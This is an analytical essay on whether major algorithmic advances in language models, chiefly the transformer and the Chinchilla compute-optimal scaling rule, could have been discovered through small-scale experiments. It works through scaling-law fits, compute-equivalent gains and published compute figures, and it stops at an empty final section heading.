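# Whether the largest algorithmic gains in AI could have been found with small experiments

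## What it means for an advance to be discoverable at small scale

Developers of AI language models can improve them in two main ways. They can use more computation in training, or they can change the method, such as the design of the network, the rule that adjusts it, the balance between model size and quantity of text, or the choice of text. A better method lets a model reach the same ability with less computation, and researchers call the accumulation of such savings algorithmic progress. Some of the largest savings seem to be modest in small models and very large in large ones. It is far from obvious whether a researcher with little hardware could have recognised the methods behind them in small trial runs, or would have had to wait until somebody trained a model near the largest size of the day.

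The answer matters to governments that restrict AI chip sales, because the restrictions might slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. It also matters to forecasters of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate progress by improving AI software while the stock of hardware stays fixed.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, wrote that the largest advances of the past "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". His chief example was the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. Yet the Google team that introduced the transformer in 2017 trained every model in its paper on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), according to Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation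 in Frontier AI Models*. Much of the apparent conflict arises because Josephson and Barnett measure different things, and explaining the difference requires some terms.

### Compute, loss and compute-equivalent gain

Compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual approximation, which appears in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 90 million parameters on 1.8 billion tokens therefore takes about 10^18 FLOP. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss is its average error at that task, so lower is better.

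Loss falls with compute in a regular way. Scaling laws describe this regularity for a given architecture and algorithm, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fit a common form:

L = E + A / C^α

Here C is compute, L is loss, and E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the starting level, and the exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Plotting L − E against C on logarithmic axes gives a straight line whose steepness is α.

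A compute-equivalent gain compares two such lines. It is the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. A method that needs half as much compute has a gain of 2x. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) credits the measure to a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, who devised it for improvements made after pretraining.

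Gundlach and colleagues made the measure more general by treating the gain as a function f(C) of the old method's compute. A run of the new method with C/f(C) operations matches a run of the old method with C. If the two lines on the logarithmic plot are parallel, f(C) is the same number everywhere and the gain is scale-independent. If the new method's line is steeper, the gap widens with compute and the gain is scale-dependent. The algebra is short. Setting the two losses equal, with the same E, gives

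f(C) = k × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

where k is a constant. A small difference between exponents can thus turn into a large difference in compute, provided that the lines stay straight for long enough.

Gundlach and colleagues note that the measure misses methods that save time or energy without reducing the amount of arithmetic, and methods that make a model more useful without making it better at predicting text. The measure is also undefined if the old method stops improving before it reaches the new method's performance, because no amount of compute would then make the two equal.

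### Four questions behind one phrase

Someone who says that an advance "needed" large compute may be answering any of these questions:

1. How much compute did the inventors spend?
2. Does one small run show any improvement over the old method?
3. Does a scaling ladder, a series of small runs of increasing size, predict what the method will gain in a much larger run?
4. At what scale did the gain become large?

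In an invented example, method X gives a 3x gain at every scale. Method Y gives a 2x gain at 10^18 FLOP, and this gain grows 1.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Exponents of 0.070 for the old method and 0.085 for Y would produce this growth, and both are within the range Gundlach and colleagues measured for real language models. The last column of the table, calculated from those exponents, shows how much lower the loss is with Y than with the old method at equal compute, excluding the irreducible part.

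| Compute of the old method (FLOP) | Gain from X | Gain from Y | Reduction in loss from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 3x | 1.3x | 2.4% |
| 10^18 | 3x | 2x | 5.7% |
| 10^19 | 3x | 3x | 8.9% |
| 10^22 | 3x | 10x | 18% |
| 10^24 | 3x | 23x | 23% |

A researcher who tests both methods once, at 10^18 FLOP, picks X, which is the wrong choice for anyone who plans to train at 10^24. The researcher might not even notice that Y works, because the differences in loss are small and other things affect the loss too. Gundlach and colleagues found an example while preparing a baseline from the LSTM, the type of network that the transformer displaced. Their small LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, and 5.9 without it. After subtracting their estimate of the irreducible loss, this one setting made a difference of about 13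 per cent, more than twice the effect of Y at 10^18 FLOP. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore hide a real gain or produce a false one. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 article from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues for larger experiments on these grounds, because when a method's gain grows with compute, a bigger run makes it easier for the method to beat a well-tuned rival.

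Now suppose that the researcher runs Y and the old method at 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, and the gains are 1.3x, 2x and 3x. Y only matches X at 10^19, but its gain clearly grows with scale, and if that trend continues, Y will be worth about 23x at 10^24. All six runs together use about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/45,000 of the compute for the large run they are meant to inform. According to Forethought's article, one test would be enough for a gain known in advance to be scale-independent. Researchers test at several scales because they don't know in advance whether a gain is scale-independent.

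A ladder is still an extrapolation, though, and this one reaches five powers of ten beyond its top rung. Had the researcher measured growth of 1.4-fold per tenfold increase in compute, the forecast for 10^24 FLOP would have been 15x; growth of 1.6-fold would have given 34x. Y beats X in both forecasts, so the error would not change the decision. Gains that shrink with scale are a bigger problem. A method worth 4x at 10^18 FLOP would win the single test, but if it lost a fifth of its gain with each tenfold increase in compute, it would be worth only 1.05x at 10^24. This seems to happen in practice. An Epoch AI overview of software progress quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

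The same overview raises a harder case, in which training with human feedback and training for reasoning might have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but very valuable on much larger ones. If a method does nothing below some threshold of scale, experiments below that threshold will all show a 1x gain, leaving no trend to extrapolate. Each major advance has to be examined separately to determine whether it had such a threshold.

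The compute the inventors used is the easiest of the four facts to look up, but it is limited evidence of how much the discovery required. Barnett added up the compute for the experiments in each paper he studied. He regards the totals as a lower bound on what the inventors used, since papers leave out failed and exploratory runs. The discovery itself could have required less than the total, because a team short of chips could have found ways to use less compute. Teams with more hardware also tended to report more compute, which we would expect regardless of how much their ideas needed. A small reported total is therefore informative, since it puts an upper limit on the compute needed to produce the published evidence, while a large one may only reflect the size of the team's cluster. The first paper's total also excludes later work, often by other people, that tested the method at larger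 scale.

The scale at which Y's gain became large is different from the scale at which Y could have been discovered. The gain passes 10x at about 10^22 FLOP, but a ladder ending at 10^19 FLOP would have revealed Y. Because most of the benefit arrived in models far larger than its inventors could train, a historian could easily conclude, wrongly, that only people with large computers could have found Y. Josephson's phrase "to develop and validate" could lead readers to the same mistake, because evidence that a method helps mainly at large scale bears directly on the size of the gain and only indirectly on the compute needed to find the method.

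### How small is small

FLOP counts are easier to judge when converted into time on a chip. Barnett equates five H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of compute, with 5,000 trillion operations per second, or about 10^15 per second for each chip at full speed. Training runs reach only part of that speed. Assuming 40 per cent, which is an ordinary figure, one H100 performs 10^18 FLOP in about 40 minutes. The ladder for Y, including runs of the old method on every rung, would take the same chip about 15 hours.

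Most training compute figures for the largest models are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* describes 10^23 FLOP as roughly the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Its predecessor, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, fell below that mark in Epoch AI's data. The table *Compute-intensive models* puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still names Grok 4, also from 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. Developers often don't disclose these figures, and the same summary reports that the compute of frontier language models is growing about fivefold a year, so more recent models may well have used more.

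| Compute (FLOP) | Time on one H100 at 40% | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 42 minutes | a model with 90 million parameters |
| 4 × 10^19 | 28 hours | all experiments in the transformer paper (Barnett's estimate) |
| 10^23 | 8 years | roughly GPT-3 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | 1,700 years | GPT-4 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 40,000 years | Grok 4 |

People at leading laboratories use "small" for much larger experiments. The researcher Tom Davidson had objected that frontier-scale runs might be unnecessary because researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson called this a fair point, but replied that a small experiment at such a laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. The arithmetic supports him. Four hundred H100s running for a week deliver about 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to train a model in the class of GPT-3 but only one five-thousandth of the estimated training compute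 for Grok 4. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including those used to serve customers. A thousandth of that fleet would deliver 10^23 FLOP in under two days.

Two people can therefore disagree about whether an advance was discoverable in small experiments even when they have the same run in mind. A claim that it was discoverable needs a number, in FLOP or at least in model size, and a date.

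### Two definitions of dependence on scale

The terms for the gains themselves cause similar confusion. Gundlach and colleagues call a method scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain grows or shrinks with compute, regardless of the size of the gain in a small run. Sanderson and colleagues use "compute-dependent" more narrowly, for a method that brings little benefit or does harm at a baseline level of compute but brings a large benefit at a higher level. They contrast it with a method that brings similar gains at both levels.

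Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, uses yet another definition. In his essay, an advance is compute-independent if its benefits appear at small scale and "continue or accelerate" as scale increases. Method Y, with a gain of 2x at 10^18 FLOP and more above it, is compute-independent by Josephson's wording but scale-dependent for Gundlach and colleagues. Under Josephson's definition, the label also depends on the size of the first experiment. Below about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, the formula for Y gives a gain of less than 1x, which means Y does slightly worse than the method it is supposed to replace, and anyone who started there would call it compute-dependent.

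Sanderson and colleagues write that their label "compute-dependent" refers to where the benefits of an advance are validated and fully realised, and that such innovations may often first come to light in smaller experiments. The essay blurs this distinction. Under their definition, the transformer can be compute-dependent even though it was developed on eight GPUs, and the label alone doesn't establish how much compute it would have taken to find. The definition of Gundlach and colleagues is easier to work with because it includes a quantity that can be measured at several scales and implies nothing about discovery.

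## The transformer

Before the transformer appeared in 2017, most researchers who modelled text used the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. The two designs differ in how an earlier word influences the prediction of a later one, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on the hardware and the length of the text as well as model size.

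### How the two networks read text

An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a memory, c, from each token to the next. The memory is a list of numbers of fixed length. When token t arrives, the network combines it with its own previous output, h, to compute some new content g and three gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f controls how much of each old entry survives. The input gate i controls how much new content enters, and the output gate o controls how much of the memory the network passes on to the layers that predict the next token:

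c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

A recurrent network cannot start step t until step t − 1 has finished, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many arithmetic units the chip has. Researchers can keep the chip busy by processing many passages at once, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, notes that the chip's limited memory restricts how many can be processed together when passages are long. The fixed-length memory c is a second bottleneck, because a name in the first sentence can affect a prediction 500 tokens later only if it survives 500 updates to c.

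Self-attention, the transformer's replacement for this memory, lets each token consult the others directly. Every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token it may consult, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of d_k, the length of a key, converts them into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and adds up the values in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation becomes

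Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

In a language model, a mask blocks each position from using later tokens, which would reveal the token the model is learning to predict. The whole text is already available during training, so the layer can process all positions at once in a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs handle efficiently. A trained transformer still generates text one token at a time.

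For a sequence of n tokens with d numbers per token, Vaswani and colleagues estimated that a self-attention layer takes about n² × d operations and a recurrent layer, such as an LSTM layer, takes about n × d². Attention therefore needs less computation when n is smaller than d, which was 512 in their base model, far more than the number of tokens in most sentences. A recurrent layer must also perform about n operations one after another, and a signal may have to pass through n steps to connect two distant tokens. In a self-attention layer, neither number grows with n.

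Attention seems to help most on long texts, although the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text with contexts of 1,024 tokens. With equal numbers of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but they predicted later tokens less well. This comparison was per parameter, so it doesn't show how much compute each network needs to reach a given loss.

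### Translation on eight GPUs

Vaswani and colleagues were working on machine translation. Their base model had 65 million parameters and trained for 12 hours on eight P100 GPUs. The big model had 213 million parameters and took 3.5 days on the same machine. By Barnett's figures, those eight chips together had less than a tenth of the peak speed of one H100. The table compares the models with their main rivals on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. GNMT was Google's LSTM-based system, and ConvS2S used convolutions in place of recurrence. An ensemble combines several trained models.

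| System | English–German BLEU | Compute (FLOP) | English–French BLEU | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
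| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

On German, the base model beat GNMT with a seventh of the compute and beat the GNMT ensemble with about a fiftieth. On French, where the training set was eight times larger, the base model still used very little compute but scored below every rival in the table, and only the big model beat them. A team that had tried only the base model on French would have had a much less exciting result.

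Vaswani and colleagues estimated these FLOP figures by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and by one assumed speed for each type of GPU. The estimates therefore count the time a GPU sits idle waiting for a previous step as computation, so part of the transformer's advantage in the table comes from its parallelism.

Barnett's total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all the models in "Attention Is All You Need" is lower than the paper's own method of estimating compute would give. The two big models, one for each language pair, account for 4.6 × 10^19 by themselves. Eighteen experimental variants, each using roughly as much compute as the base model, would bring the total to about 1.1 × 10^20. That would take a little over three days on one H100, compared with 28 hours for Barnett's total. It is still only about a tenth of the compute behind the GNMT ensemble for French. Unreported failures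 would add to the total, but the published experiments were well below the largest scale in their field.

"Attention Is All You Need" also gave some evidence that the transformer could cope with little data. A four-layer transformer trained on only 40,000 sentences to produce their grammatical trees scored 91.3, against 88.3 for an earlier recurrent network trained on the same data.

"Attention Is All You Need" reports results for transformers with 28 million to 213 million parameters, and quality mostly rose with size. But it includes no recurrent networks of matching sizes, so its results could show that the transformer was ahead but not whether its lead would grow with size.

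### A scaling ladder for both networks

Years later, Gundlach and colleagues built such a ladder from transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained the models on web text in sequences of 128 tokens, with 40 tokens for every parameter. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, changes with model size. For each type of network, they therefore tried eight rates at each of eleven sizes in short runs and fitted a curve through the best ones. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, less time than one big translation model took to train in 2017, although on a newer chip.

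They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to each network's best results at 10^16 FLOP and above. The networks included a modern transformer and a "retro" version with four later refinements removed to approximate the 2017 design.

| Network | Exponent α | Coefficient A | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
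| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 |

Writing R for the reducible loss, L − 1.9, the fitted law is R = A / C^α. Solving for compute gives

C = (A / R)^(1/α)

To reach R = 3.4, the modern transformer needs (86.2 / 3.4)^(1/0.093), or about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP. The LSTM needs (39.7 / 3.4)^(1/0.067), or about 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP, which is 6.8 times as much. To reach R = 2.5, the transformer needs 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP and the LSTM needs 8.4 × 10^17, which is 25 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues report ratios of 7.9 and 29. Rounding the exponents to three decimals could account for these small differences.

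The gap widens because the exponent 1/α is larger for the LSTM. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the transformer (2^(1/0.093)) and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM (2^(1/0.067)). Each halving therefore multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's by about 18.

### The gain depends on whose budget stays fixed

"How large was the gain at 10^19 FLOP?" has two correct answers. Eliminating R from the two fitted laws gives

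LSTM's budget fixed at C: gain = 2.4 × 10^−4 × C^0.280

Transformer's budget fixed at C: gain = 9.4 × 10^−6 × C^0.388

The first formula is the usual compute-equivalent gain, which starts from the old method's compute budget. It grows 1.9-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The second starts from the transformer's budget and gives the compute an LSTM would need to match its performance. It grows 2.4-fold, because the LSTM has to reach a lower loss and its loss falls more slowly with compute.

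| Fixed budget (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the transformer has it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.7x | 6.2x |
| 10^16 | 7.1x | 15x |
| 10^17 | 14x | 37x |
| 10^19 | 49x | 220x |
| 10^22 | 340x | 3,200x |

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77x at 2017 compute levels. They note that this is slightly above earlier estimates of 60x in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and 20x to 50x at around 10^19 FLOP by Sanderson and colleagues. With the rounded fits, 77x corresponds to an LSTM trained with about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. If the transformer is given that much compute instead, the ratio is about 400x. Estimates of the transformer's importance from the same data can therefore differ fivefold, depending on which model's compute is fixed.

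### Could a small experiment have revealed it?

Gundlach and colleagues warn that scale-dependent advances may look modest at small scale, so limits on compute could hinder their discovery as well as their use. Their own experiment fits poorly with a strong version of this claim, because the modern transformer was already several times more efficient at about 10^15 FLOP, which one H100 performs in a few seconds. The two fitted lines cross only at about 10^13 FLOP. The formula is not reliable at so small a scale, but the fits give no sign of a threshold at any scale where researchers would work.

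The 2017 transformer had a smaller advantage over the LSTM than the modern transformer does. The modern transformer's 7.9x gain comes from fitted lines, and at that loss its line extends below the range of the fit. The individual training curves give 5.9x. At the same loss, Gundlach and colleagues found that the modern transformer's gain over the retro one was 1.33x from the fits and 2.7x from the curves. Dividing the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM by its gain over the retro transformer puts the 2017 design about 6x ahead of the LSTM by the fits, but only about 2x ahead by the curves. I would put more weight on the curves, since they are measurements at the relevant scale.

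A gain of 2x is easy to miss. According to the fits, even the modern transformer's loss at 10^15 FLOP is only about 0.45 lower than the LSTM's, while a bad dropout setting in the same study raised the small LSTM's loss by 0.6. Researchers in 2017 also had good reason to distrust reported gains over the LSTM. A month after the transformer paper, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) used an automatic tuning program to re-test two newer recurrent designs that had better published results than LSTMs on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. After tuning, a plain LSTM with 24 million parameters reached a perplexity of 58.3 (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better), while the tuned rivals of the same size reached 59.7 and 62.2. Finding good settings for one such LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

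In August 2017, two months after the transformer's debut, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* reported another record for a plain LSTM on the same text. Careful work on one of the standard small benchmarks was still improving the old design's results. Melis and colleagues did not test a transformer, so their results don't count against it directly, but they do show how unreliable a single small comparison could be.

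Penn Treebank is also a poor guide to results at large scale. Models pass over its text many times, so doing well depends largely on preventing them from memorising it. Gundlach and colleagues kept the compute small but used plenty of fresh text, and the dropout settings that Melis and colleagues recommended made results worse. Small runs need to resemble the large one to predict its results, and the usual small benchmarks in 2017 did not.

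In speech, the transformer did lose at small scale. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers at Amazon to predict the next moments of a recording, using 23,000 hours of speech. The LSTM was better at small sizes. But its exponent was 0.167 and the transformer's was 0.197, with the same irreducible loss for both, and they concluded that the transformer would eventually be more efficient if the trends continued. Their exponents imply that the gain grows about 1.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who ran a single small test would have rejected the transformer, but a series of small tests at increasing sizes showed that it was catching up.

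On text, a ladder of small experiments would have shown that the gain was growing, but not precisely how large it would become. Suppose a researcher knew the exact gain at an LSTM budget of 10^17 FLOP, but misjudged the difference between the exponents by up to 25% in either direction. The forecast gain would then be between about 50x and 120x at 5 × 10^19 FLOP, and between about 150x and 760x at 10^22 FLOP. Both ranges are wide, but the transformer would be more efficient than the LSTM anywhere within them.

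A team like Google's had the hardware to run this ladder in 2017, though it might have taken weeks on the chips of the day. Knowing how to run it was probably the harder part. Gundlach and colleagues balanced model size against the amount of text using rules that other researchers worked out between 2020 and 2022. Researchers in 2017 also had little reason to look for a difference in slope, because a study that year by Hestness and colleagues had found that scaling exponents varied little between architectures.

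### How good was the LSTM?

All of these gains depend on how good the losing network is, and nobody has tuned large LSTMs with anything like the effort that went into transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that thorough tuning at every size might narrow the gap or even change the slope. Similarly, researchers long believed that SGD, the older and simpler rule for adjusting a network, was inherently worse for transformers than the newer Adam, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

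The LSTM in this experiment was also unusual. Its largest version had a single layer of 384 units and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The table that stores a vector for each token therefore held 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, which left about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer had more than half of its parameters in its layers. Gundlach and colleagues also tried a two-layer LSTM, and it was worse at every scale. This partly answers the objection, but a two-layer network is still much shallower than a modern one.

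The sequences of 128 tokens probably favoured the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens. But the LSTM was also at a disadvantage because Gundlach and colleagues, following the practice of 2017, let it learn from connections across only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could learn from all 128. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Some of the headline figures are also extrapolations. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP, by the usual approximation. According to the fit, an LSTM needs about eight times that much compute to reach the loss at which the gap is 29x. The 29x figure therefore seems to be extrapolated, and the 77x figure extends the fitted line by more than a factor of 100.

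### Recurrent networks since the transformer

*ParaRNN* (2025) provides a newer test of the extrapolation. It presents a method for training LSTMs with a modified internal design in parallel along the sequence, and compares them with other networks at sizes from 400 million to 7 billion parameters. At the smallest size, each network trained on 10.5 billion tokens, or about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The transformer reached a perplexity of 17.0 and the modified LSTM reached 18.4. Mamba2, a state-space model, did better than both at 16.5. State-space models are also recurrent, but they update their memory by a simpler, linear rule that is easier to compute in parallel.

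The difference between 17.0 and 18.4 is only 0.08 in loss. At the same compute, the fits of Gundlach and colleagues predict a difference of about 0.64. With their transformer exponent and irreducible loss, 0.08 converts to a gain of 2x to 3x, while their formula gives more than 60x. The conversion is rough because the two studies used different text and very different LSTMs, and a comparison at one size can't show whether the gap was growing. I still find the discrepancy too large to dismiss. It suggests that much of the extrapolated gain comes from using a thin, shallow LSTM in the small experiments, and that a deep LSTM with a modern training recipe would have been a far stronger baseline.

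No such competitor to the transformer existed in 2017, however. Large LSTMs then had to process text step by step during training, and counting operations ignores the time this wasted. If the transformer's arithmetic advantage was smaller than the fits suggest, more of its practical advantage must have come from parallel training. Small experiments easily reveal this benefit because researchers can time the training. Vaswani and colleagues had a record-breaking German translation model after 12 hours.

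*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison since then. The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM whose main layers can train in parallel, and whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. The study covers 672 training runs on models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, with 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP per run. At equal compute, the xLSTM had a lower loss than a conventional transformer across the whole range. It uses less compute to combine tokens, so the best xLSTM for a given compute budget has more parameters than the best transformer. Its advantages grow with the length of the text.

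Several of the researchers, including Hochreiter, work at NXAI, the company that develops the xLSTM, so an independent replication would be useful. Beck and colleagues measured loss and speed but not performance on practical tasks. They also did not test mixture-of-experts models or hybrids, which combine attention with recurrent layers, although they cite an earlier study in which hybrids improved on transformers. Even so, the result weakens the case that attention is the only design that benefits from large scale. The growing gap in the small experiments was between the transformer and the LSTM of the 1990s, and it apparently does not extend to recurrent networks in general.

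The whole xLSTM study used 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the training of GPT-3. But the xLSTM was already ahead in the runs that used the least compute, each of which would take one H100 about two hours, and it was still ahead in runs that used 30,000 times as much compute.

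## Compute-optimal training: from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling law

A developer who has settled on the transformer must still decide how many parameters the model should have and how much text to train it on. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, for N parameters and D tokens, so a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens if the compute budget is fixed. With 10^21 FLOP, for example, a developer could train 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens, or 10 billion parameters on 17 billion tokens. A model that is too small has too few parameters to benefit fully from so much text, and training a model that is too large ends before it has learned much. The model size that gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget is called compute-optimal.

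OpenAI researchers published a rule for finding this size in 2020. DeepMind researchers published a very different one in 2022, after experiments with much larger models. On its face, the 2022 rule is a good example of an advance that needed large compute.

### Kaplan's rule

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Their parameter counts left out the embeddings (the table of token vectors). They concluded that the best model size and amount of text grow as

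N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

Kaplan and colleagues also warned that their scaling laws must break down at or before about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Their measurements of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text, implied that the amount of text should grow as C^0.54, about twice the exponent in their rule. Beyond the breakdown point, the rule would predict a lower loss than so little text could support. They conjectured that transformers might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Another possibility was that the rule gave large models too little training text.

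### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, trained models of many sizes on each, and estimated the size at which loss was lowest. Third, they fitted a formula for loss to all the runs. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for the growth of the best model size with compute, against Kaplan's 0.73, so model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate.

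The Chinchilla recommendation is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this number as an empirical calibration because it does not follow cleanly from the fitted coefficients.

The main test was a comparison with Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. It also did better on 58 of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. However, Hoffmann and colleagues also used a newer version of the Adam optimizer for Chinchilla and stored its parameters more precisely during training. These changes clearly helped a 680-million-parameter model, so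 they probably account for some of Chinchilla's lead.

Barnett estimates that the research behind the Chinchilla scaling law used 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 2.6 × 10^20 for each of 400 models. That total must exclude Chinchilla itself, which took about 5.9 × 10^23. The law's inventors used thousands of times more compute than the transformer's inventors did.

But Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a much smaller test. They trained two models, each with 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of Gopher's compute. One had 2.8 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, and the other had 4.7 billion, close to Kaplan's. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

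### What the switch was worth

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain from switching rules by assuming that Hoffmann's formula for loss is correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first number is the irreducible loss. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it reads more. Minimising L while holding 6ND at C gives the best split. Along that path, the compute needed to reach a reducible loss of R is

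C = 5.4 × 10^19 / R^6.5

Kaplan's rule, converted to the same units, is N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27. Putting these values into the loss formula gives the reducible loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule:

R_K = 28,738 / C^0.248 + 20.3 / C^0.0756

For a budget C, the compute-equivalent gain is therefore

gain = C × R_K^6.5 / (5.4 × 10^19)

Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as their 2023 compute level. At that budget, the remaining loss under Kaplan's rule, R_K, is 0.09 + 0.43, or about 0.53, and most of it comes from the text term. The best split makes the two terms nearly equal and reaches the same loss with 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a gain of 3.7x.

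The table shows the gain recalculated at five budgets. The last column instead uses the constants that *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) obtained by refitting the formula to Hoffmann's data.

| Budget (FLOP) | Model size, Kaplan | Model size, Hoffmann's formula | Gain, original constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.7 million | 10 million | 2.6x | 2.1x |
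| 10^18 | 50 million | 81 million | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 640 million | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.7x | 2.3x |
| 5.8 × 10^23 | 800 billion | 32 billion | 14x | 6.5x |

The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules give the same model size, about 180 million parameters, at a budget of roughly 6 × 10^18 FLOP. This is well within the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues trained. Loss also changes little when a model is somewhat larger or smaller than the best size. At 10^20 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model more than twice the best size, but this wastes less than a fifth of the compute. A rule fitted to models in this range could therefore have a badly wrong exponent and still give good model sizes there.

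This pattern would have misled a researcher who only measured gains. On a scaling ladder from 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP, the better rule's advantage would have seemed to fade from 2.6x to almost nothing. (The formula may be inaccurate at 10^16, which is far below Hoffmann's smallest budget.) Recording the best model size would have been much more useful. Between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, it grows tenfold if model size and training text should grow equally, and 29-fold if Kaplan was right. Gundlach and colleagues cite the switch to Chinchilla's rule as an advance that looks modest in small experiments, which is true of its effect on loss but much less true of its effect on the best model size.

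### What laboratories actually did

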